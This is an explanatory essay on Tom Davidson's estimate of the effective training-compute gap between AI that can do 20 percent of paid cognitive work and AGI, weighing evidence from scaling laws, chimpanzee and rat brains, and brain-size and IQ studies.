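# Estimating the effective FLOP gap between 20 percent and full automation of cognitive tasks

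## What the effective FLOP gap measures

The effective FLOP gap measures how much harder it is to build AI that can do all the mental work people are paid to do than AI that can do a fifth of it. An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computers run it on a very large body of data and gradually adjust it. The usual measure of that effort is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The gap is how many times more training FLOP the stronger AI needs than the weaker one, after an adjustment for better algorithms. Forecasters state it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a gap of four OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

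The measure comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson wanted to forecast "takeoff speed", roughly the number of years between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that could replace human thinking throughout it. To do that, he first needed to estimate the gap. His best guess was about four orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he thought anything from one to eight plausible.

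He borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, a landscape where each patch of ground is a kind of mental work, with arithmetic on the low ground and science and art on the peaks. The area of a patch represents how much people earn doing that work, and its height represents how much training an AI needs to do it. As AI improves, water rises over the land. The gap is the rise in water level between the point when a fifth of the land is under water and the point when all of it is.

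### The tasks and the two ends

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does, or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much of a plumber's day, such as looking at the leak, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second what to do next. The definition excludes only the purely physical part of a job.

To turn such tasks into a percentage, Davidson's full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives each task T a weight equal to its share of pay in 2020:

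weight of T = (what everyone earned while doing T) ÷ (what everyone earned in total)

Each task is weighted by the time people spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay. If a lawyer on $100 an hour and a clerk on $25 an hour each spend an hour proofreading, the lawyer's hour counts four times as much. "20 percent of cognitive tasks" therefore means tasks that account for a fifth of the pay, which may differ considerably from a fifth of the hours or a fifth of the occupations. The tasks are also meant to be very small. Drafting a contract, for example, breaks up into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, until each piece is something AI either can or cannot do.

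Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps the target constant but makes it less realistic, because new kinds of work appear and the pay attached to a task tends to shrink once machines do it cheaply. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft gave machine translation as an example and suggested recalculating with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year matters.

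Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily perform" it. This means that it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could take over the task, and that they could finish these adjustments within a year if they made them a priority. An impressive demonstration does not meet the second condition if a firm would need five years to rebuild its procedures around the AI. Because the measure concerns what AI is capable of, firms do not need to have made the change, and AI could pass the 20 percent mark while most offices carried on as before.

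The definition leaves out the cost of running the AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* justifies this with a rough calculation. A rented data-centre chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for $1 an hour, and a common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so matching the brain's computing power already cost only about $10 an hour. Davidson admits that the first AI able to do some valuable task might still be very expensive to run, and that a surge in demand for chips could push prices back up.

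The upper end of the gap is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It may be one system or a collection of narrower ones, though Davidson thinks his model fits a collection better.

Davidson acknowledges that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5 percent. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measure would start too late to capture much of the change it is meant to cover. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so 20 percent of tasks corresponds to $10 trillion a year. That is about what AI at this level could add if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. The estimate may be too high because many jobs have a physical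 component that this AI could not take over, or too low because AI would probably produce more work than the people it replaced. By the same calculation, 1 percent of tasks is worth $500 billion a year. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson concluded that AI was still below 1 percent at the time.

### Effective compute

Counting raw FLOP would miss half of what developers do to improve AI, because they also find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Davidson combines both in one quantity:

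effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

"Software" is the efficiency of algorithms relative to those of 2020. If a 2025 algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The unit is then the 2020-FLOP, the number of operations a result would have needed with 2020 algorithms. At the chip price above, $100 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3.6 × 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP if algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020. Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the total.

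To measure the gap in 2020-FLOP, Davidson assumes that with enough compute, experts in 2020 could have trained AGI using the ideas of the time, given about two to five years to experiment. He calls the amount of compute needed the AGI training requirement, and his median guess for it is 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of compute can replace, the upper end of the gap cannot be expressed in this unit.

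The reviewer of the draft had a different worry, that algorithmic progress may not multiply compute by the same factor at every scale. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* cites measurements comparing two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which modern language models use. The compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If algorithmic progress generally works like this, a distance of four OOMs with the old design is about 3.4 OOMs with the new one (4 ÷ 1.18). The figure comes from one change of design, and it concerns errors in prediction rather than the share of jobs that AI can do. Still, it gives some reason to think that a gap in 2020-FLOP overstates the distance developers will have to cover with later methods.

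### From model size to training compute

Some of the evidence about the gap is about size, especially the evidence on how much more an animal or a person can do with a bigger brain. To use this evidence, Davidson needs a way to convert model size into training compute.

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. N is the model's size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. To test this, they trained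 Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

Under compute-optimal scaling, a model ten times larger should be trained on ten times as much text, so its training takes about 100 times the compute, or two OOMs more. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and one with 10 billion needs 1.2 × 10²².

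The three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used imply that a tenfold larger model needs 2.0 to 2.2 OOMs more training compute. The earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), favoured size over data and implies only about 1.4 OOMs. After critics questioned the statistics behind the newer rule, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They used three readings of the original parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2 percent, and the best ratio of training data to model size stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

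However, developers often depart from the optimum on purpose. A small model is cheaper to run, and if millions of people will use it, the savings cover the cost of extra training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is about 95 times the compute-optimal amount of text, so training used nearly two OOMs more compute with no change in model size. The exchange rate holds between models with the same ratio of text to parameters, but it fails badly for a pair like LLaMA-3 and Chinchilla.

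### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it. AI can perform a task if a single copy can do it, but automating the task also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email writing only when its copies can write more than a billion comparable emails a day.

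The effective FLOP gap compares two training runs, so it measures when AI could perform the tasks, while Davidson's takeoff forecasts concern when AI could automate them, which also requires enough computing power to run it at scale. His post on the draft, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses the label "100%-AI" for AGI plus enough computing power to do every instance of the work. In his model, AGI and 100%-AI usually arrive within a year of each other, because training a system takes so much more compute than running it. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, he calculates that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time the first one existed. If AGI instead takes little compute to train, much less hardware would be available to run it, and a shortage of copies could delay automation.

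### From a width to a number of years

The width matters because it converts into time:

years to cross the gap = gap in OOMs ÷ growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

The speed is the sum of three growth rates, one for each factor in effective compute. Davidson expected the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, while companies put a rising share of the world's AI chips into it, and by about 0.4 once that share could rise no further. He used an average of 0.5. At that rate, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years to cross, not counting any speedup from AI that accelerates its own development. The faster early growth matters most for narrow gaps, so he estimated that a gap of two OOMs would take two or three years, instead of the four implied by the average rate.

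Growth has been faster than he assumed. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute behind frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, before counting any improvement in algorithms. A 2025 revision of Davidson's model, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, added a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and estimated that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, or nearly 1.1 OOMs. It kept his estimate of a four-OOM gap, which would take a little under four years to cross at this rate. The forecast therefore halved without any new evidence about the size of the gap.

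Once AI can do part of the work of AI research, the speed at which developers cross the gap depends on how much of it they have already crossed, so dividing the gap by a fixed speed no longer gives the crossing time. Davidson therefore built a simulation, which the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents as a model of economic growth with the gap as one of its inputs. Modeling human investment more carefully lengthened his eight-year estimate to about twelve years, and including automated research then shortened it to about five.

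If the AGI training requirement is fixed, a wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier. For example, if AGI takes 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP, AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks takes 10³² with a gap of four OOMs and 10³⁰ with a gap of six. A wider gap also brings AGI sooner, because the weaker AI has longer to help with research. When Davidson narrowed the gap in his model, takeoff became two years shorter and full automation came about three years later.

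### Where the four OOMs come from

Nobody has measured the gap, and Davidson describes his evidence as only weakly informative. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations, which he weights unequally. The amount of compute that AGI is likely to require and how far the AI of the time fell short of the 20 percent mark both limit the size of the gap. Two more considerations come from machine learning: how quickly models improve within one field as training grows, and how much more training some fields take than others. He also considers the length of the tasks that a model must learn from, and the practical difficulty of handing over part of a job while people keep the rest. The last two are biological: how ability varies with brain size among humans, and how it varies between humans and other animals.

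## What chimpanzee, rat and human brains suggest

People do all the work that the gap covers and chimpanzees do almost none of it, yet a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. If that difference is enough to cross the gap in animals, a modest increase in training compute might be enough in AI. Davidson bases one of his biological estimates on this comparison and checks it against a similar one with rats. His best guess from both is about three OOMs, and he considers one OOM plausible.

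### From brain size to training compute

The *Takeoff speeds report* first compares the computing power of chimpanzee and human brains. Davidson uses the number of synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other, as a rough guide to how many operations a brain performs each second. By his reading of the data, humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and slightly more than three times as many synapses. He allows another factor of three for better "software", in case the human brain gets more out of each operation. Multiplying the two factors, he estimates that the human brain is about ten times as powerful.

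He then converts the factor of ten into training compute in two ways. If the brain corresponds to a trained model, ten times the computing power means a model ten times larger. Training it takes two OOMs more compute, because compute-optimal scaling also requires about ten times as much data. If growing up corresponds to the training run, the increase is only one OOM, because humans and chimpanzees learn for about the same length of time and the human brain does ten times as much computing in those years.

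With every quantity in OOMs, the two conversions are:

gap by model size = 2 × (brain size + software)

gap by lifetime learning = brain size + software + learning time

Davidson estimates that human and rat brains differ in size by two OOMs. He adds one OOM for software and 1.5 for learning time, since a human childhood is far longer than a rat's.

| Comparison with humans | Brain size | Software | Learning time | Gap by model size | Gap by lifetime learning |
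|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rat | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The model-size conversion doubles the software term in OOMs, which is debatable. It would count an algorithm that is three times as efficient as nine times the compute, whereas effective compute counts it as three times. If the human brain's better software works like a more efficient algorithm rather than a larger model, the chimpanzee estimate falls from 2 OOMs to about 1.5, and the rat estimate from 6 to 5.

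The small size of the human genome is a good reason to take lifetime learning seriously. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's general design, its way of learning and some instincts, but each animal has to learn the rest during its life. On this view, evolution is like researchers designing a model, and childhood is like the training run.

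Erdil estimates that a person's brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. Davidson's AGI training requirement of 10³⁶ is at least 11 OOMs higher, so he is not assuming that AI learns as efficiently as a child. He uses only the ratio between two brains and assumes that it still holds for a learner that needs far more compute. He notes that brains may gain more from extra size than AI does because they learn better, or less because their experience does not grow with their size.

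### Counting neurons and synapses

The best-known neuron counts come from neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, which turns brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives 86 billion neurons for humans and 28 billion for chimpanzees, a ratio of 3.1. She predicted the chimpanzee figure from brain mass, since the number of neurons in primates rises almost in proportion to it. The ratio therefore largely reflects the difference in brain mass.

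The human figure of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to four male brains and calculated that the true male average could lie between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and its data imply an average of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, who led the second group, nevertheless defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). If the chimpanzee figure stays at 28 billion, the lowest and highest of these numbers give human-to-chimpanzee ratios of 2.2 and 3.5. Across that range, the model-size estimate changes by only 0.4 OOMs.

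A larger correction might come from counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Most of the brain's neurons are elsewhere, mostly in the cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* cites an estimate of 8 billion cortical neurons for the chimpanzee, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* says that humans have roughly twice as many as other great apes. Human counts vary here too. Three studies summarised in *The uniqueness of the human brain* give averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. With a factor of two instead of three, the chimpanzee estimates become 1.6 OOMs by model size and 0.8 by lifetime learning.

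Counting synapses moves the ratio in the other direction. *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* (Sherwood, Miller and colleagues, 2020) reports synapse counts from two areas of the cortex in 25 primate species. Brain mass varied 500-fold, but synapses per cubic millimetre varied only 1.9-fold and showed no trend with brain size. Larger brains had more widely spaced neurons, with more synapses on each. Humans had the most synapses per neuron, though not many more than expected for a primate with a brain that large.

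Herculano-Houzel puts the human brain at about 1.5 kilograms and the chimpanzee's at about 400 grams, so if synapse density is constant, humans would have nearly four times as many synapses. This extrapolation is rough because Sherwood and colleagues examined only two brains from each species and did not estimate whole-brain totals. The ratio is reasonably close to Davidson's "a little over" three, and using four would raise the estimates only to 2.2 and 1.1 OOMs.

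The software factor is a guess, and it matters more. Without it, the chimpanzee estimates fall by half, to about 1 and 0.5 OOMs. Some of the anatomy suggests little redesign. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region, long associated with planning and judgement, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Herculano-Houzel likewise describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. But the way it learns may have changed in ways that would not show up in a neuron count. Sherwood and colleagues describe a gene, duplicated only in the human line, that makes synapses mature more slowly and may keep the brain adaptable for longer, but nobody knows how to express such a change as a number of operations.

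The difference in size between rat and human brains is uncertain. Rodent brains follow a different scaling rule, in which brain mass grows as the 1.5th power of the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number. By the same rule, a rat's two-gram brain should have roughly 150 million. The human brain would then have nearly 600 times as many, a difference of 2.8 OOMs instead of Davidson's two. The rat estimates would become 7.6 OOMs by model size and 5.3 by lifetime learning.

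Davidson, however, was counting synapses. Researchers at the University of Chicago found fewer synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of primates than in mice (UChicago Medicine, *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*). If the same holds for rats and for the rest of the brain, the ratio of synapses is lower than the ratio of neurons and closer to his figure.

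All of this assumes that more neurons bring more ability. Herculano-Houzel argues that they do, and that the sheer number of neurons may account for human abilities. She notes that among primates, absolute brain size predicts performance better than size relative to the body. Gorillas, for example, outperform capuchin monkeys, whose brains are larger for their bodies but smaller overall. Comparisons beyond primates are harder. An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as a human's, but its cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons.

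Experiments within a species give mixed results. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) reports that results from guppies bred for different brain sizes support the link between neurons and ability, that results from laboratory mice do not, and that humans show a moderate effect that differs between the sexes. It concludes that the evidence remains ambiguous even for primates. Neuron counts may be accurate enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate but still be a poor measure of what makes a brain capable.

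### Whether the animals mark the ends of the gap

Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives the effective FLOP gap only if chimpanzees can do about 20 percent of cognitive tasks and humans can do all of them. Davidson's tasks include small pieces of work, such as perceiving a scene and deciding how to move, and chimpanzees do some of these very well. If the pieces they can do account for more than a fifth of pay, chimpanzees are already past the 20 percent mark, and the gap between 20 percent and full automation is wider than the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

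On the other hand, an animal that cannot follow a written brief or a conversation could "readily perform" almost no cognitive tasks in Davidson's sense. If chimpanzees can perform close to zero percent of tasks, the step from chimpanzee to human also includes the increase from about zero to 20 percent, which is not part of the gap, so the estimate would be too high.

There is also a problem at the human end. People learn only one or two occupations in a lifetime, but the lifetime-learning estimate uses one person's upbringing for an AI that must do every job. Much of what a single AI system learned in one occupation would help in the next, but the total experience it needed would still exceed one person's education. This is a reason to think that one OOM is too low.

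Davidson says he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible than the rat comparison, but he gives no argument. The rat comparison does need a much bolder assumption. The chimpanzee comparison uses the animal as it is, but rats plainly cannot do a fifth of human mental work. The rat comparison therefore depends on what a brain the size of a rat's might do if evolution had shaped it for useful work, and Davidson says only that it is "not crazy" to think rats could do a fifth if they had been selected for it.

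### What human evolution shows about returns to brain size

Before Davidson wrote, people already disagreed about whether it is fair to imagine such an animal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated human evolution as evidence about AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Our ancestors' brains grew severalfold over a few million years, and further advances did not take longer and longer to evolve. The result was a species with far greater powers than its relatives. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging the brain if the benefits had fallen away quickly. Yudkowsky inferred that extra investment in intelligence did not meet steeply diminishing returns on the way from apes to humans. Applied to training compute, this favours a narrow gap.

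Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to this kind of argument in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on knowledge, so their failure at these is weak evidence of what a brain of that size could do. When evolution has not selected for a skill, a few simple changes may improve it enormously once it begins to matter. Humans also beat chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly with investment.

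If Christiano is right, an AI with about as much computing power as a chimpanzee, but trained for office work, would do much more of it than a chimpanzee could. It might already be able to do well over 20 percent of cognitive tasks, in which case the 20 percent point would correspond to a smaller brain, perhaps one closer in size to a rat's. The choice between Davidson's two animals therefore depends partly on this dispute. The gap is one or two OOMs if we judge by what chimpanzees can actually do, and larger if we allow for what selection might have enabled a smaller brain to do.

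Erdil's account of evolution gives Christiano some support. Erdil argues that the reasoning skills separating humans from chimpanzees are too recent for natural selection to have refined them much. We would expect a small change to bring a large improvement at that early stage, but it may not do so in an AI that developers have trained on reasoning for years.

Yudkowsky's side replies that evolution did not select humans for programming, accountancy or particle physics either, yet people learn all three. This suggests that human evolution produced a general ability, and that a smaller brain bred for office work might still lack it. Evidence from animal brains alone cannot settle whether AI has a comparable threshold for general ability.

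The energy that brains use also allows another interpretation of the fossil record. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain uses 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, so the human brain needs about 516, a quarter of the body's energy. The growth from an orangutan-sized brain to ours added about 360 of these. She suggests that great apes could not find enough time to eat for a brain like ours, and that cooking removed this limit by making food quicker to eat and richer in usable energy. In that case, our ancestors' brains may have grown because their bodies could supply more neurons with energy, and the growth need not mean that each additional neuron brought as much benefit as the last.

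### The part that culture played

Another objection is that modern workers differ from chimpanzees mostly because they inherit languages, tools, number systems and methods that took thousands of years to accumulate, rather than because of their neurons or software. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, within the range of people today. Neither species farmed or wrote, nor did our own for most of its history, and nobody alive then could have done much of the office work of 2020. If brains of the same size go with such different abilities, brain size cannot explain the whole difference between chimpanzees and modern workers.

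Experiments with children support the same conclusion. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and physical causes, but the children were far better at learning from others and at communicating. By this account, humans start out only slightly ahead in general reasoning, and their lead grows because they can absorb what others know.

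One reply is that the capacity to absorb culture comes from the brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to hold a conversation, much less do a job. A modest biological change may have made cultural learning possible, and that learning then multiplied the change's effect over many generations. The larger brain would then be responsible for the outcome, even though it took a very long time to appear.

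Language models, small and large, train on the written record of human culture. More compute helps a model use that record better, but it does not reproduce the change from an animal without culture to one with it. If most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans came from culture, ten times the compute should improve AI less than the comparison implies, and the gap should be wider than two orders of magnitude. But models already have access to that culture, unlike chimpanzees, so they may have less far to go. The objection therefore makes the estimate less certain, but it is unclear which way to correct it.

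### AI has a different pattern of strengths

The most serious objection, which Davidson raises himself, is that AI's abilities vary much more from task to task than any animal's do. Someone with a brain too limited for ordinary work cannot multiply seven-digit numbers either, but a calculator can, even though it can do nearly nothing else. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the objects in a photograph until the 2010s. Many language models can read 50,000 words in about ten seconds and answer complex questions about them, which no human can do.

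AI's strengths are almost the reverse of a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees have excellent sight and coordination, which natural selection refined over a very long time, but they lack language and advanced reasoning. AI became fluent in language before it could control a robot well enough to work on its own in unfamiliar places. So there is no reason to expect AI to have anything like a chimpanzee's overall ability when it can first do 20 percent of tasks. It can reach 20 percent through the tasks that suit it while remaining worse than a chimpanzee at others.

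AI's unusual strengths widen the gap because they reduce the compute needed for the easiest fifth of the work without making the hardest tasks, which determine the compute needed for AGI, any easier. Suppose, for illustration, that AI with a chimpanzee's general ability needed 10³⁴ 2020-FLOP and AGI needed 10³⁶, as the model-size conversion implies. If AI's particular strengths let it do a fifth of the work at 10³², the gap would be four OOMs, even if the comparison of brains were exactly right.

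Davidson treats both animal comparisons as underestimates. His best guess for the gap is three orders of magnitude, which is above the chimpanzee range of one to two and below the rat range of about four to six. He gives the animal evidence a weight of only two out of five.

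## What brain size, IQ and the range of human skill suggest

Comparing people with one another avoids some of the problems of comparing species. Nearly everyone who takes an IQ test grew up with language and the tools of a modern culture, so culture explains less of the difference between test takers than between humans and chimpanzees. IQ tests combine scores on several kinds of mental problem. Test makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points.

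Davidson uses the link between brain size and IQ to estimate a gap of 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The rate at which AI has moved through the range of human skill so far suggests a gap more like 3 to 7 OOMs.

### From a larger brain to IQ points

The *Takeoff speeds report* credits most of this argument to Paul Christiano. The argument starts from brain-scan research, which Davidson reads as showing that a person with a 10 percent larger brain scores about 4.5 IQ points higher on average. Davidson assumes that a brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, and that making an AI model 10 percent larger helps it as much as a 10 percent larger brain helps a person.

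He then extends the relationship to a brain ten times as large. Increases of 10 percent compound, so it takes about 24 of them to reach a factor of ten:

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 24.2 steps

24.2 steps × 4.5 points ≈ 110 points

A rise of 110 points would take someone from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson's intuition is that a mind at 45 could do less than a fifth of cognitive tasks and a mind at 155 practically all of them, so this rise would cover the gap. Under compute-optimal scaling, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to a gap of two OOMs. Davidson's summary of the report uses slightly different figures, 5 points for each 10 percent and 120 points for a tenfold increase, and also arrives at about two OOMs.

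The result halves if we convert brain size to compute based on lifetime learning, since people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. It also halves if we use a narrower IQ range, such as the 55 points from 70 to 125 that Davidson tries.

| IQ span | Gap by model size | Gap by lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 70 to 125 | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

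Lifetime learning seems the better conversion. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* knew of some evidence that species with more cortical neurons spend longer learning. For example, cats first pass a simple test of searching for hidden objects at about two weeks, and humans at about eight months. But the reviewer knew of no such evidence within a species, and recommended halving the estimate. Compute-optimal scaling also gives a larger model more data, which should improve it by more than brain size alone improves a person.

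### How strongly brain size and IQ go together

The figure of 4.5 points depends on how much brain size varies and on the correlation between brain size and IQ. A correlation is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfect. With a correlation of 0.24, people who are one SD above average in brain size score 0.24 SDs, or 3.6 points, above average in IQ.

For the second, Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay for an AI safety research organisation. He puts one SD of brain volume at about 12 percent, so a tenfold increase is about 20 SDs. Together they give:

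IQ points for a tenfold larger brain = correlation × 15 × (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.12) ≈ correlation × 305

This formula gives Davidson's 110 points only if the correlation is 0.36. If one SD of brain volume were 10 percent instead of 12, a correlation of about 0.3 would be enough.

The first MRI study reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and IQ in healthy men, but later studies mostly found much weaker ones. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices about which studies to include and how to combine them, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish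 strong results, and that reported correlations had shrunk over the years.

Gignac and Bates had argued for a higher figure in *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017). They reanalysed studies of healthy adults from an earlier meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group and sorted them by the quality of the IQ test. The correlation was 0.23 with "fair" tests, 0.32 with "good" ones and 0.39 with "excellent" ones, and they found no sign of publication bias. Test quality matters here because a poor test understates any real correlation, and the FLOP gap concerns ability rather than test scores. However, the 0.39 figure comes from only 565 people.

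Some large studies point the other way. Gideon Nave and his colleagues found that brain size explained only about 2 percent of the variation in test performance, according to Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much*. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, which would give 43 IQ points for a tenfold larger brain.

The table below applies the formula to several correlations, keeping Davidson's span of 110 points. It includes a study of siblings by Lee and colleagues, which provides evidence on whether brain size causes differences in IQ.

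| Source of the correlation | Correlation | IQ points per tenfold brain | Gap by model size | Gap by lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, lowest | 0.10 | 30 | 7.2 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs |
| Lee and colleagues, within families | 0.18 | 55 | 4.0 OOMs | 2.0 OOMs |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, main estimate | 0.24 | 73 | 3.0 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| Greenblatt | 0.30 | 91 | 2.4 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
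| Pietschnig and colleagues, highest | 0.37 | 113 | 2.0 OOMs | 1.0 OOM |
| Gignac and Bates, best tests | 0.39 | 119 | 1.9 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs |

Davidson's estimate of two OOMs is therefore near the low end of the range consistent with the data. Using the main estimate from the largest meta-analysis gives a gap of three OOMs.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

Enlarging a model changes its size and perhaps little else, so the human evidence applies to models only if larger brains cause higher scores. Greenblatt mentions two other factors that could explain part of the correlation. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers scores in other ways, and harmful mutations may make a brain both smaller and less efficient.

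Comparing siblings is a good way to test whether brain size affects intelligence. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used a sample of 1,022 people and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher on intelligence tests. The correlation was 0.18 after adjusting for measurement error. Earlier studies had not found this link within families, but each had fewer than 100 participants.

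Lee and Morris (2025), in a review of genetic research on intelligence, explain that comparing siblings rules out marriage patterns as the explanation for the correlation. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large heads, their descendants would inherit genes for both traits, which would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. But siblings receive a random mix of the same parents' genes, so such marriages would not make the larger-brained sibling score higher.

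Genetic studies offer another test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores, but many variants that raise scores should do so without changing brain size. Lee and Morris report this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, while only 151 of the 243 most strongly linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. They conclude that the link is "probably causal". However, the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants for brain size, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

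More recent work is compatible with this. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,289 people, using genetic variants as a kind of natural experiment. The strongest effect was in one part of the prefrontal cortex, where a larger surface area predicted higher intelligence.

If a brain's computing power depends on its number of neurons rather than its volume, the gap could be narrower. Davidson estimates the effect in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, using tissue data from 94 human brains. Larger brains were less densely packed, so 85 percent more volume went with only 61 percent more neurons. By neuron count, 10 percent more computing power takes about 13 percent more volume, which goes with 5.8 IQ points. A tenfold increase in computing power would then add about 140 points, and crossing 110 points would take only 1.6 OOMs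 by model size. Davidson left the adjustment out to be conservative and warned that his arithmetic might be wrong.

### Extending the line to a tenfold larger brain

Even if the slope is right, researchers have measured it only over the narrow range of human brain sizes. If one SD is 12 percent, people three SDs above the average have brains about twice as large as people three SDs below it. Davidson's estimate extends the line to a factor of ten, and he calls this extrapolation heroic.

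If an average brain of 1.5 kilograms corresponds to an IQ of 100, the line implies that gaining or losing 55 points means multiplying or dividing the weight by the square root of ten. An IQ of 45 would correspond to a brain of 0.47 kilograms, only slightly heavier than a chimpanzee's, and an IQ of 155 to one of 4.7 kilograms, about as heavy as an elephant's.

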